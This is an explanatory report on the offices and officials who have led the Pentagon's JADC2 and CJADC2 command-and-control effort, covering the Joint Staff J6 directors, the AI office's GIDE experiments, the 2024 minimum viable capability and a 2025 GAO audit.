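# Who has led the Pentagon's JADC2 and CJADC2 command-and-control effort

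## What CJADC2 is and which offices share charge of it

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Defense Department's effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all its armed services and its allies so that they can act on the same data. The lead has moved between the Joint Staff's J6, the directorate for command, control, communications, computers and cyber; the Pentagon's AI office, called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) for most of its existence; and the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian. The Army, Navy and Air Force have continued to buy most of the equipment that CJADC2 would connect.

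Command and control, or C2, covers how commanders learn what is happening, decide, and direct their forces. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the Defense Department set out its goals for an all-service version, named JADC2, in 2019. In 2023 the department added "Combined", the military's word for operations with allies, to the front of the name, making it CJADC2. In *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, Demarest (2023) quoted Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the AI office, as wanting to signal that US forces fight alongside partners all the time.

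### From detection to strike

Suppose a Navy ship or an Air Force jet detects an enemy target that an Army unit is best placed to hit. In the scenario Stars and Stripes used to explain CJADC2, the ship or jet transmits its data, the data is rapidly analyzed, and ground forces strike. Defense officials have compared the matching step to the way Uber pairs riders with well-placed drivers. CJADC2 software would pair a target with a well-placed weapon, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) includes this comparison and explains that such coordination is difficult because each service built its own tactical network, and an Army network could not exchange data with a Navy or Air Force one.

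Data reach a military operations center from several systems, on several displays, and analysts pick out what they need and type it into yet another system. This is nicknamed "swivel chair" analysis. In the example, somebody would have to read the ship's report off one screen and re-enter it where the Army unit can see it. Analysts retype data partly because the data may, as GAO noted, have different classification levels or formats, which somebody has to reconcile. But retyping is slow, and leaving the data in separate systems prevents the use of AI, since software cannot usefully sort them there.

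Speed is the main argument for changing this. Under joint doctrine, commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but defense officials have argued that future wars may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds. The military has consolidated some systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported the Pentagon AI chief's remark that one platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. That is real progress for operators who had to switch between systems, but it is a small share of the work. Full command and control in a contested battlespace would mean linking hundreds of critical systems, according to GAO. The department originally promoted the idea as connecting every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard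 that goal as unrealistic and unhelpful.

### Where AI enters and where a person decides

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command and control into three functions: "sense", "make sense" and "act". Sensing means collecting and sharing data from every domain (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). Making sense means using those data to understand what enemy and friendly forces are doing and will probably do next. Acting means deciding what to do and sending the decision to the forces that must carry it out.

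Officials assigned AI chiefly to the middle function, where machines would pull data straight from the sensors and process them in bulk. This is AI decision support, meaning software that sorts data, flags threats or proposes options for a human commander, who makes the decision. In the example of the ship and the Army unit, the software would pick the ship's detection out of the incoming data, mark it as a likely threat, and give the commander a short list of responses to choose from, including the Army strike. *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026), an Army account of the concept, lists much the same tasks for AI: sorting data, identifying targets and analyzing what the enemy might do. The human decision belongs to "act", which the strategy defines as combining the human elements of decision-making with technical means.

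On paper, then, the line is clear enough. Three details make it less so.

In October 2024, the officials who coordinate CJADC2 finished a list of 12 functions that its systems should perform. According to GAO's summary, one is the ability to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses". Generating options is decision support, but selecting the best one could mean ranking them for a commander or something closer to choosing, and GAO's summary does not specify which.

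The strategy also predicted that AI tools would create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". This means a senior commander would approve certain responses in advance, and a set event would release them. A person would still decide, but before the event and without having seen the particular target.

A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and officials there told GAO that advanced AI tools might one day raise that to 5,000. Around the clock, that would be an increase from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds. A large staff could divide the work, but nobody could give each target as much attention as the lower rate allows.

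The Congressional Research Service raised a related worry in 2022, that commanders may receive recommendations without understanding the information or process behind them. It also reported that the military says it intends to keep humans involved throughout. How far they stay involved will depend on what the software is used for. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official called it "a big deal" to move from a platform that generates targets for people to review to one that commanders use directly for targeting.

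### A concept without a program

Officials have consistently described CJADC2 by what it is not. On its page *CJADC2*, the AI office (CDAO) calls it "not a single system" but a series of interconnected capabilities. In briefings from 2020 to 2024, the coordinating officials said it was not an acquisition program or a program of record with set benchmarks for cost, schedule and performance, and that it had no single end-state.

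CJADC2's lack of program-of-record status matters most for leadership, because whoever takes charge of the concept does not automatically get a budget or the power to order the services to comply. A program of record is a formally approved program with its own line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. CJADC2 as a whole has neither, and the J6 told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that there would be no single program or line item for it. The department requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025, but that is the total for many activities.

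Officials requested more than $2 billion for command-and-control applications in fiscal 2027, up from about $240 million planned for the year before, according to the budget papers covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). They attributed the increase to a move from "rapidly deployed product to program of record". Most of the money is for Maven, while CJADC2 itself remains a concept.

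The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (2026), a letter from an advocacy group to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, compared CJADC2 with Golden Dome, the missile defense program. Golden Dome has one general in charge, Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, with a budget of $175 billion, a deadline at the beginning of 2029 and a direct line to the deputy secretary. For CJADC2, the association could find only an AI chief with many other duties, whose office claims "a major role". It asked Congress to order a study of how CJADC2 is managed. Two weeks later, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told his technology chief to assess whether CJADC2 needed a single program manager.

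The comparison is fair on accountability, but it is less certain that a central program would deliver more. In the 1990s the Pentagon began the Joint Tactical Radio System, which had a joint program office and a plan to replace 25 to 30 families of mostly incompatible radios. The department spent roughly $15 billion over 15 years and canceled the program in 2011, partly because planners had not understood how hard mobile networks would be to build. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had this sort of history in mind in 2021 when he explained why JADC2 would be different. He complained that traditional programs spend years refining requirements and more years building before fielding anything.

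The JADC2 strategy instead called for JADC2 to "overlay" the programs that the services and agencies already ran, though it acknowledged that those programs routinely produced equipment fit for only one domain. This approach kept the existing work moving and left the services and agencies in charge of it.

### What each office can do

The J6 is part of the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser. The J6 drew up the JADC2 strategy. It also writes guidance and checks requirements, the formal statements of what a new system must be able to do. It works mainly through a cross-functional team of generals, admirals and senior civilians from the services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. The deputy secretary chartered the team in January 2020, and by April 2025 the J6's deputy director shared the chair with the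 AI office. Under its charter, the team develops frameworks and recommends, but does not decide, how the department should allocate resources.

The J6 can supply the requirement that program managers need to justify spending, but the funding has to come from somebody else. When the department was setting up an acquisition office to tie the services' JADC2 projects together, one official told DefenseScoop that systems would not get connected without both. The official added that the person with the integration job would have to "cajole people to talk to each other".

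The AI office builds and buys software. In a December 2021 memo, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a post to lead it, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021), and the office opened in February 2022. It absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and the team behind Advana, the department's data and analytics platform. In *Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as the office's head, Martell (2024) said that, unlike the Pentagon's usual policy offices, his had orders "to do and deliver" as well as oversee. Its CJADC2 team worked on a shared data layer and decision support tools for commanders, and the office ran the Global Information Dominance Experiments to test them.

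That gives the office a product to offer users, which the J6 lacks, but it does not give the office ownership of other people's data. AI office officials told GAO that the department would have no single data repository and that their software would instead connect data in existing systems run by others. The office has also lost some standing. Since August 2025 its head has reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. In November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its website now names only two officials, Cameron Stanley, who runs it, and his deputy.

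Only the deputy secretary can direct both efforts. Hicks signed the JADC2 implementation plan on March 15, 2022, according to Seapower's *DoD Announces Release of JADC2 Implementation Plan* (2022). Two years later, she announced the first usable version of CJADC2 and credited the AI office with a critical role, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (2024). Feinberg has since used the same position to reassign responsibility for Maven. The deputy secretary is the closest thing CJADC2 has had to an overall leader, but also helps run the rest of the department.

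The 11 combatant commands, each responsible for operations in a region or a function, are the intended users of CJADC2. They employ the forces that the services organize, train and equip, so a combatant commander's staff would handle the ship's detection and the Army strike. Several commands have not waited for a department-wide product. For example, Northern Command has its own AI-based decision support system, and Central Command has its own network for sharing information with allies.

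The services hold the largest share of practical power. Shephard Media's *Congressional criticism prompts creation of new office to oversee JADC2* describes how they carry out the concept through parallel projects that they fund and manage themselves: the Army's Project Convergence, the Navy's Project Overmatch, and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. A service short of money will tend to protect its own programs before joint ones.

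Moving the AI office under research and engineering did not change this, because the undersecretary does not control service budgets either. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the research and engineering office worked with Indo-Pacific Command to prototype a system for coordinating attacks across the services. The system stalled after the prototype stage, and the department is now handing it to the Air Force as a program. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO has proposed letting the Pentagon's technology chief review the services' research budgets in advance and flag inadequate ones, which would take an act of Congress. All three military departments objected, saying it would cause delays, restrict their autonomy and add to their workload.

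## The Joint Staff's J6 directors and the limits of their authority

The J6 directors had to coordinate CJADC2 among services that controlled their own budgets. At least four officers, all lieutenant generals, have held the post since the effort began in 2019, and it was vacant for about four months in 2023.

### Shwedo and the early experiments

Air Force Lieutenant General Bradford Shwedo was already J6 director when the department set out its goals for JADC2. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General Bradford J. "B.J." Shwedo*, dates his appointment to July 2018.

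Much of Shwedo's authority came from other people. In *Holding the Line for Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, an interview with the military communications association AFCEA shortly before he retired in late 2020, he said that JADC2 was in the portfolio of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Hyten, and that the chairman, General Mark Milley, was interested in it. He named four meetings where the important decisions came up, covering operations, budgets, requirements and acquisition. Other officials chair all four. Shwedo said he was getting support in those meetings, but that midlevel leaders were harder to win over than very senior or very junior people.

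Backed by Hyten and the deputy secretary, Shwedo stopped granting extensions to programs whose equipment failed to connect with other systems or had cyber weaknesses. Those programs had been able to ask for an extension and promise a plan to fix the problem, but Shwedo said few of them then fixed it. During Bold Quest, an exercise with allies in Finland in 2019, a software patch kept an aircraft's communications system from connecting to controllers on the ground. Normally the aircraft would have flown without the link and waited for a later update, but this time the leaders made the team repair it on the spot.

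This is about as close as any J6 director came to giving the services an order on connectivity. But a director can only make a program fix faults in a particular system, such as a radio, and cannot make a service pay for a shared network. Milley had also given the services the lead on the main parts of the joint concept, with the Air Force leading command and control, the Navy long-range strikes and the Army logistics.

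Shwedo expected AI to shorten the time commanders need to decide. In September 2020 the Air Force held a large demonstration of its Advanced Battle Management System, in which machine learning helped leaders choose weapons to use against cruise missiles and other targets. Shwedo said that what he saw there greatly sped up briefings on possible courses of action. He also suggested using peacetime to work through scenarios and write the criteria that machines would apply in war. People would then make part of the judgment in advance, and its quality would depend on the scenarios they had used. The JADC2 strategy later called for pre-approved authorities, which would also have people make some decisions in advance.

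### Crall and the strategy

*Maj. Gen. Dennis Crall Nominated as Joint Staff CIO, Director* (Nelson, 2020) reported in May 2020 that Crall, a Marine, had been nominated to succeed Shwedo. Crall took over on October 5 and soon argued that the effort did not belong to his own directorate. "This is warfighting business. It's not J-6 business," he told Garamone in *Joint All-Domain Command, Control Framework Belongs to Warfighters*.

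Crall reasoned that people who think of JADC2 as a communications project expect it to take decades and start by asking which radio or antenna to buy. He wanted them to start with what a commander needs in order to strike quickly, and only then look at which existing systems fit. He also distrusted the usual remedy of adding an interface between two systems built separately. In his experience, most things labeled interoperable did not work together, and changing one end meant changing many other things.

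It is a good argument about design, but it left ownership unsettled. The "warfighters" who would use JADC2 were mainly in the combatant commands, while the services bought most of the equipment. His staff's strategy also laid JADC2 over the services' existing programs, which made some of the interfaces he disliked hard to avoid.

Crall argued that the military needed AI because of the volume of sensor data. He told Garamone that the data was arriving "in torrents" and would go unused unless the military automated its handling. He thought commanders could already decide quickly if given refined information, but that refining it would take some level of AI. AI would therefore prepare the information, and commanders would make decisions as before. This was a narrower role for AI than Shwedo had described, in which machines would apply criteria that people had set earlier.

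The strategy took about another half year. At the start of December 2020 it was roughly 80 percent complete and was expected to have nine to 11 lines of effort, according to *Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall Offers Update on Joint All-Domain C2 Strategy* (Edwards, 2020). In January 2021 Crall brought more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland to discuss data standards, access rules and the interfaces software uses to exchange data. He called the meeting "a stage-setting event", according to *Data Summit Syncs Joint Strategy, Standards* (Eimers, 2021).

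Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the strategy on May 13, 2021, as Vergun (2021), in *DOD Looking for Advanced Command, Control Solution*, reported. Some accounts, including GAO's, date it to March 2022, which is when the department released an unclassified summary. The final version had five lines of effort, which the U.S. Department of Defense's summary lists:

1. Establish a JADC2 "data enterprise", so that forces can find and use one another's data.
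2. Establish a "human enterprise", covering the people who will work with it.
3. Establish a "technical enterprise", covering networks and other infrastructure.
4. Integrate nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2.
5. Modernize information sharing with allies and other mission partners.

Before the strategy, Crall said, "we had no northern star". He explained in Air Force Times' *With Austin's signature on JADC2 strategy, top general says it's 'delivery time'* that he could now compare the services' experiments against a single line of effort and ask which parts complied. The comparison was useful for spotting gaps, but neither Crall nor the cross-functional team could withhold money from an experiment that didn't comply.

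The deputy secretary then signed the implementation plan in March 2022. Army Brigadier General Rob Parker, who directed the cross-functional team, was in charge of overseeing the work, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Crall told reporters that month that having a strategy had helped clarify JADC2's "end state", as C4ISRNet (2022) reported. But in its own briefings, which GAO later compared, the team said JADC2 had no single defined end-state. Both can be true if Crall meant a general direction, but a service would have needed something more definite to judge whether its program was on course.

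Crall also depended on technology that other offices had to supply. At his June 2021 briefing he said JADC2 needed an enterprise cloud (computing and storage shared across the department), better networks, and "zero trust" security, which checks every user and device each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. He added that technology that works around Washington would probably not work in austere conditions, so troops would have to test it there. Crall did not manage JEDI, the department's main contract for such a cloud, or its replacement. The department canceled JEDI a month after the briefing and did not award the replacement until December 2022, after he had left.

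He also said the department would adopt the best results of the services' experiments only if they came without proprietary limits or "vendor lock", where switching suppliers becomes too costly or disruptive to attempt. Four years later, officials from several organizations told GAO they feared vendor lock because the AI office had relied on one contractor's AI software during its experiments. AI office officials said they were getting vendors to improve the interfaces that let other software connect, which would ease the problem. The J6 had stated the condition but could not enforce it on another office's purchases.

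### O'Brien, the new name and the vacancy

Air Force Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien directed the J6 from August 2022 to August 2023; AFCEA's *O'Brien Nominated for Assignment as CIO, J-6* reported her selection. In her first months, the cross-functional team issued a reference design, which is a set of instructions for developers on structuring data so that other systems can use it. The J6 and the new AI office co-sponsored the Global Information Dominance Experiments.

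By the end of O'Brien's term, JADC2 had become CJADC2. Palmieri at the AI office, not O'Brien, gave the public explanation that Demarest reported. The idea of including allies predated the name. Crall had said in 2020 that allies should join during the framework's design and not as "a bolt on" afterward, and the strategy gave partners their own line of effort.

O'Brien left while Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, was blocking the usual quick approval of senior military promotions to protest the department's policy of paying travel costs for service members who sought abortions. No successor had been confirmed, so Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, a senior officer in the directorate, filled in as director and chaired the cross-functional team.

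BryerJoyner described JADC2 as "a verb", and the team's briefings listed "a noun" among the things CJADC2 is not. In this sense, it is something forces do: they sense, make sense and act together, well or badly, with many combinations of equipment. The department therefore can't buy it, install it and declare the work finished. Three years earlier, Crall had complained about people who read the requirements and saw only nouns.

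The description is accurate and discourages people from waiting for one perfect system, but it also makes failure hard to identify. An auditor can check whether a radio arrived on time and on budget, but can't tell whether "commanding together" has improved without an agreed measure, such as the minutes between detecting a target and deciding how to respond.

It is hard to tell how much the vacancy harmed the effort. In September 2023 the cross-functional team signed a campaign plan for 2027, with goals and deadlines for developing command and control, so planning at least continued. An acting director probably lacked influence in the kind of senior meetings that Shwedo had relied on.

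### Isaacson and the current leadership

Tuberville lifted most of his holds on December 5, 2023, and Army Lieutenant General David Isaacson became J6 director on December 18. He had earlier worked on interoperability in the directorate and was later chief of staff at US Cyber Command, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Lt. Gen. David T. Isaacson*. He planned to add AI and data posts to the Joint Staff, which would give it more in-house expertise in a field where the AI office had most of the staff and software.

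The cross-functional team finished two further documents in his first year. The first was a campaign plan for 2030, signed in May 2024. The second was the initial capabilities document, completed in October, nearly five years after the deputy secretary chartered the team. Such a document identifies gaps in what the military can do and proposes ways to close them. This one also contains the list of 12 functions for CJADC2 systems. It was probably the most practical thing the team had produced, because the office's main formal power concerns requirements.

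The Joint Chiefs' website still listed Isaacson as director in May 2026, though the biography there dated from January 2024. It is unclear who holds the post in December 2026. The Joint Chiefs' *Mark Schraeder* identifies the vice director as Schraeder, a civilian who was previously chief information officer at US Army Forces Command.

### The 2025 audit

GAO reviewed CJADC2 from December 2022 to April 2025 at the request of the House Armed Services Committee. Its auditors read classified and unclassified plans, analyzed the cross-functional team's briefings, and interviewed the team, the AI office, the services and all 11 combatant commands. They judged their findings partly against federal internal control standards, under which an organization should set measurable goals and check its progress against them.

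By then the team had written a strategy, an implementation plan, a technical architecture, a reference design, a review of existing efforts, two campaign plans and the capabilities document. GAO concluded that together they did not provide a framework for guiding investment or tracking progress. Air Force officials and some combatant command officials said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead US forces in a war with China, was among those asking which capabilities to put first.

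In fairness to the capabilities document, it was only six months old when GAO published, and officials in the military departments had welcomed it. The Defense Department had submitted its fiscal 2025 budget request before the document existed. GAO relied heavily on interviews and did not estimate what the duplicated work had cost. The audit is therefore strong evidence that nobody could measure progress, but it is a less reliable guide to how much progress there had been.

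GAO's other main finding is more relevant to the J6. The published strategy made the cross-functional team responsible for carrying out the plan and dealing with obstacles, but CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that they lacked authority over several of the worst obstacles, including security classification. A military department may have the authority to classify its data but not to move it between classification levels, and officials said such transfers caused some of the longest delays. Neither the cross-functional team nor the AI office could change those rules. Officials who spoke to GAO did not know of anyone working on a solution.

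The intelligence agencies were another obstacle. They have their own data standards and security requirements, and often do not share their data with the wider department. The team could give them a place to discuss this but had to work within whatever restrictions they set.

GAO addressed all three of its recommendations to the secretary of defense instead of the J6. They were to create a framework for guiding and measuring investment, share lessons from experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The department agreed with the second and third. It agreed only partly with the first, saying the secretary could already evaluate progress through capability portfolio management, a process for overseeing related programs as a group. At the time of the audit, the department had not fully put that process in place for CJADC2. GAO replied that the process could largely meet the recommendation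 if it included clear guidance on investment and a way to track results.

In July 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the department had carried them out. The department may have done some of the work, but 15 months is a long time for such a costly effort to go without a confirmed way of measuring it.

### Sharing data with allies

The J6's ambitions most exceeded its powers in work with allies. US officials sometimes mark information NOFORN, which bars all foreign nationals from seeing it, and the marking can be hard to remove even when it proves too strict. Officials told GAO that a secret-level database critical to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia was marked NOFORN, so the British and Australians could not open it.

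Even when the United States is willing to share information, its allies may not have agreed to share with each other. In GAO's example, US commanders cannot put Australia and Japan on the same network if each has an agreement with the United States but they have none with each other. The Defense Department's inspector general published a separate evaluation of information sharing with allies, DODIG-2025-126, in July 2025.

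The J6 has responded by promoting common standards. Jenniffer Minks, the J6's deputy director for integration, recommended one called ACP 240 to companies and officials at a conference in June 2026. It covers encryption, access controls and standard labels for the data itself, so that protection does not depend only on which network someone has joined. In AFCEA's *What the J6 Wants You To Know*, she credited shared specifications with letting a multinational group led by the British aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales cross the areas of four US combatant commands in 2025 while partner ships joined and left.

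This is a sensible way to let partners onto a shared network without showing them everything on it. But it would not fix overly strict markings, because the software would enforce those too. Minks also said that if the military got data and its security right, "we do not have to worry" about how effective AI would be in a coalition. That seems too optimistic. Good data is necessary, but a model can still misjudge a target from accurate, properly labeled data.

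Minks said she would like to get the standard to every acquisition authority in the department, "if I could". Those authorities decide what the services buy, and the J6 still has to persuade them to adopt the standard.

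## The Global Information Dominance Experiments and the 2024 minimum viable capability

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) started at US Northern Command, the combatant command that defends the American homeland, more than a year before the AI office existed. Its commander, Air Force General Glen VanHerck, also led NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Like the J6 directors, VanHerck could not buy equipment for the rest of the department. But he needed earlier warning of an attack, and his staff could try out software that might provide it.

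### VanHerck's early rounds

In December 2020, staff from Northern Command and four other combatant commands used a digital tabletop exercise to practice a joint response to AI-generated alerts about a major power's movements. A second exercise in March 2021 included all the combatant commands and added software-suggested responses and data from live flights.

The third round ran from July 8 to 15, 2021. NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment* describes three stages. Participants first looked for earlier signs of a threat in data the military already had, then planned around broken supply routes, and finally used Matchmaker, a tool from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to generate options for deterring a crisis or defending against an attack. All 11 combatant commands took part. The Air Force's chief architect supplied much of the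 money and staff.

Northern Command had three software tools to refine. One combined radar data, another merged feeds from many sensors and social media, and the third gave the commands a shared 3D battlefield for planning, according to Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools*. If the Panama Canal closed, for instance, the commands could quickly discuss the effect on their forces, compare ways around it and assess the risk of each.

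VanHerck explained the warning software at a Pentagon briefing on July 28, transcribed in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). The software might count the cars in a parking lot at a site of interest over a long period to learn the average. If the count changed by more than a threshold set by staff, the software would alert them, and they could point a satellite at the site. He said this put commanders ahead by "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days". He also said that Northern Command had been analyzing only about 2 percent of its northern radar data, and that a machine-learning tool called Pathfinder now let it assess all of it.

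The method is plausible, and no staff of analysts could watch that many parking lots. But his public evidence for "days" was thin. His most concrete example, three extra days' notice of the Russian buildup near Ukraine in March 2021, was one he introduced to Breaking Defense as hypothetical. He also gave no false-alarm rate. A parking lot can fill because of a training course, and each false alert uses satellite time and an analyst's attention. *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (Department of Defense, 2021) notes that the department classified much of the experiment, so better evidence may exist.

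At the briefing, a reporter asked whether biased assumptions about an adversary's intentions could make such software's predictions self-fulfilling by leading to escalation. VanHerck replied that "humans still make all the decisions" and that machines only provide options. He thought earlier warning would make escalation less likely because it gives leaders time to pick up the phone or move forces to deter a threat, whereas a late warning may leave them only escalatory options. That is a good argument if the warning is correct, but moving forces in response to a false warning could provoke a crisis.

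VanHerck wanted machines to take over some of the work done before a decision. Intelligence analysts had sometimes studied data for days before releasing it. He suggested sharing the raw data sooner and letting software do some of the analysts' work, such as counting the aircraft on a ramp or spotting that a submarine was about to leave port. A commander would still decide, but perhaps using data that no analyst had examined. He called this a policy question that the department would have to settle, and said it would need the trust of Congress and the public.

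He did not think the technology was new, since companies such as Amazon and Google had long pooled data this way. He said the military could field the tools "tomorrow", but he lacked an office to buy and maintain them. He planned to ask Deputy Secretary Hicks and General Hyten, the vice chairman, to find one.

### The AI office takes over

Northern Command ran four rounds in all. In 2022 Hicks told the new AI office to relaunch the series. The office kept an experienced organizer, Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who said in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* that he had changed jobs but continued to work on GIDE. Craig Martell, who had worked on machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, headed the office.

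The fifth round, GIDE 5, took place from January 30 to February 2, 2023. Dietlin's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (2023) reports that Martell wanted to find what stopped the forces from sharing data, whether policy, security rules, poor connections or awkward user interfaces. He also wanted to show that data and AI could improve joint work, from deterrence to targeting. GovCIO's *Pentagon Developing Data Integration Layer to Enable JADC2* (2023) adds that the office wanted to inform Congress about the resources and authorities it would need. That gave the organizers a reason to document obstacles honestly, but also to present the results as a success worth funding.

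### How a round worked

GIDE 6 ran much longer, from June 5 to July 26, 2023. The organizers began with the measurements from GIDE 5 and set up scenarios resembling real operations. Military and civilian staff from every service and several combatant commands took part, some in person and some remotely.

The participants' applications were meant to draw on a common data layer, which is software that presents data from separate systems in a uniform way so that nobody has to retype it. The office wanted the layer to be "vendor agnostic", meaning it would work with any company's applications. Martell later told Congress that the 2023 rounds were intended to define and deliver this layer, initially for the Indo-Pacific, Central and Northern Commands and for international partners.

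Participants ran commercial and government applications on top of the layer. Strohmeyer had told DefenseScoop that the year's events would use cloud-based AI to integrate military data and would build up to machine-supported "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

To measure the results, the organizers were building metrics for whether a task had become faster, whether people had done it correctly and whether a given number had risen, Defense News (2023) reported. Strohmeyer said his team applied lessons within 24 hours during a round and every 90 days between rounds, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024). That is far quicker than the Pentagon's usual development cycle. The metrics were sensible, but the office did not publish the baselines or scores, and GAO later found that lessons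 from such experiments were not widely shared even inside the department.

Officials do not appear to have credited GIDE 6 with a fielded product of its own. Its work carried over into the next rounds, which focused on long-range strikes at sea. In GIDE 7, participants sent targeting data digitally from a combatant command to the unit that would shoot, then checked whether the unit had received it and whether it was good enough to fire on. In GIDE 8, that December, they did the same with more weapons.

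Martell said in the GIDE 6 press release that he was excited about "faster, more data-informed, human-in-the-loop decisions", as Perez reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. "Human in the loop" usually means that a system waits for a person's approval before it acts. But a kill chain includes several decisions, such as whether an object is hostile, which weapon to use and when to fire, and Martell did not specify in that statement which of them a person would make. The phrase could describe a system in which someone approves only the last step or one in which people check every step.

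### What Hicks announced

In August 2023 Hicks challenged the AI office and its partners to deliver a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 by the end of the year. The department declared that it had done so during GIDE 8, and Hicks announced it publicly on February 21, 2024, at a symposium in Washington.

"Minimum viable capability" adapts "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for an early version with just enough functions for users to try it and comment. Breaking Defense's *First version of all-service battle network is ‘real and ready now’* found that the Pentagon's policy on buying software defined "minimum viable product" and a similar term, but not "minimum viable capability". There was thus no standard definition by which to judge whether the office had succeeded.

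Hicks said the capability combined software applications, live data, real-world networks and new ways of operating across domains. A month earlier, Margaret Palmieri, Martell's deputy, had called it "largely a connection of existing capabilities" that shared data in new ways. Her description makes the six-month schedule more plausible, because the office mostly had to connect systems that the services and others had already built. Officials did not disclose how many systems it connected, so it is hard to judge how impressive the result was.

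Hicks declined to say where the capability was in use or what it was for, citing "security reasons". But Strohmeyer said the first year's work was meant to help the combatant commands and the Joint Staff "see globally and act globally" to deter adversaries, according to DefenseScoop's *What’s next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability*. Palmieri said the 2023 experiments focused on long-range maritime strikes for the Indo-Pacific.

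Hicks also called the capability "low latency and extremely reliable". She gave no figures for its latency, the delay between sending and receiving data, or for how often the system failed. She also didn't say which points the delay was measured between, how many people were using the system or whether anyone was jamming the network. An outsider would need these details to check her claim, but she took no follow-up questions from reporters.

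Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since the details could help an enemy choose which networks to attack. But the department could have asked independent testers to examine the classified figures and publish brief conclusions, as the Pentagon's operational test office does for many weapons. Hicks cited no such review. Her statement may well have been accurate, but the public had to rely on the officials who had ordered and built the system.

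### The budget delay

The military's ability to use the new capability was also less certain than "ready now" suggested. Congress had not passed appropriations for fiscal 2024, which had begun the previous October, and the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap funding measure. Palmieri said the AI office's budget was due to at least double that year, but that the office could not access the money needed to make the capability "truly accessible and robust". In her speech, Hicks quoted a combatant commander who had told her that advances he expected from the AI office were "dead in the water" without the appropriations.

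Breaking Defense concluded that the military apparently could not use the system yet. But Strohmeyer told reporters that combatant commands and the Joint Staff were already using it in real operations, though his team could not deliver it at the "scope and scale" they wanted. However, *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) also quotes him as saying that the department had delivered it "at scale". Most likely, some staffs had a working version and most of the intended users were waiting for money. Congress passed the defense appropriation in late March.

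Hicks and Strohmeyer described AI's role somewhat differently. Hicks said that AI could improve the speed, quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions, and that the department needed both "speed and safety". She denied that the United States was in an AI arms race. Strohmeyer put more weight on the data, saying that his team had begun to learn new things about competitors simply by combining data sets, "AI aside".

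Martell saw his office's job as getting data to the right people so that commanders could build the tools they needed. In his March 2024 testimony, he described a voluntary toolkit for checking AI projects against the department's ethical principles. Its goal was "justified confidence", meaning that users trust a model because measurements show it works within set limits. This is a better basis for trust than a general promise of human control, because a commander who approves a recommendation needs to know how often the software is wrong.

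### Plumb and the search for more vendors

GIDE 9 coincided with the Army's Project Convergence experiments, which ran from February 23 to March 20, 2024. Supply officers at the combatant commands tested software similar to ChatGPT for writing logistics plans and found that it had great potential for sorting through large amounts of detail and outlining options for a human commander. Strohmeyer was more measured, calling it neither a "panacea" nor a "Pandora's box of evil" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans in latest GIDE 9*. Supply planning is a sensible place to start, since officers usually have time to check a draft before anyone acts on it.

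That spring Radha Plumb succeeded Martell. Plumb argued that the department already had strong technical foundations for AI and that experiments had proved to be a fast way to turn technology into fielded tools, according to CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD*. But the experiments had reached fairly few companies. The office had found the more than 20 firms that worked on the 2023 campaign by approaching a limited pool.

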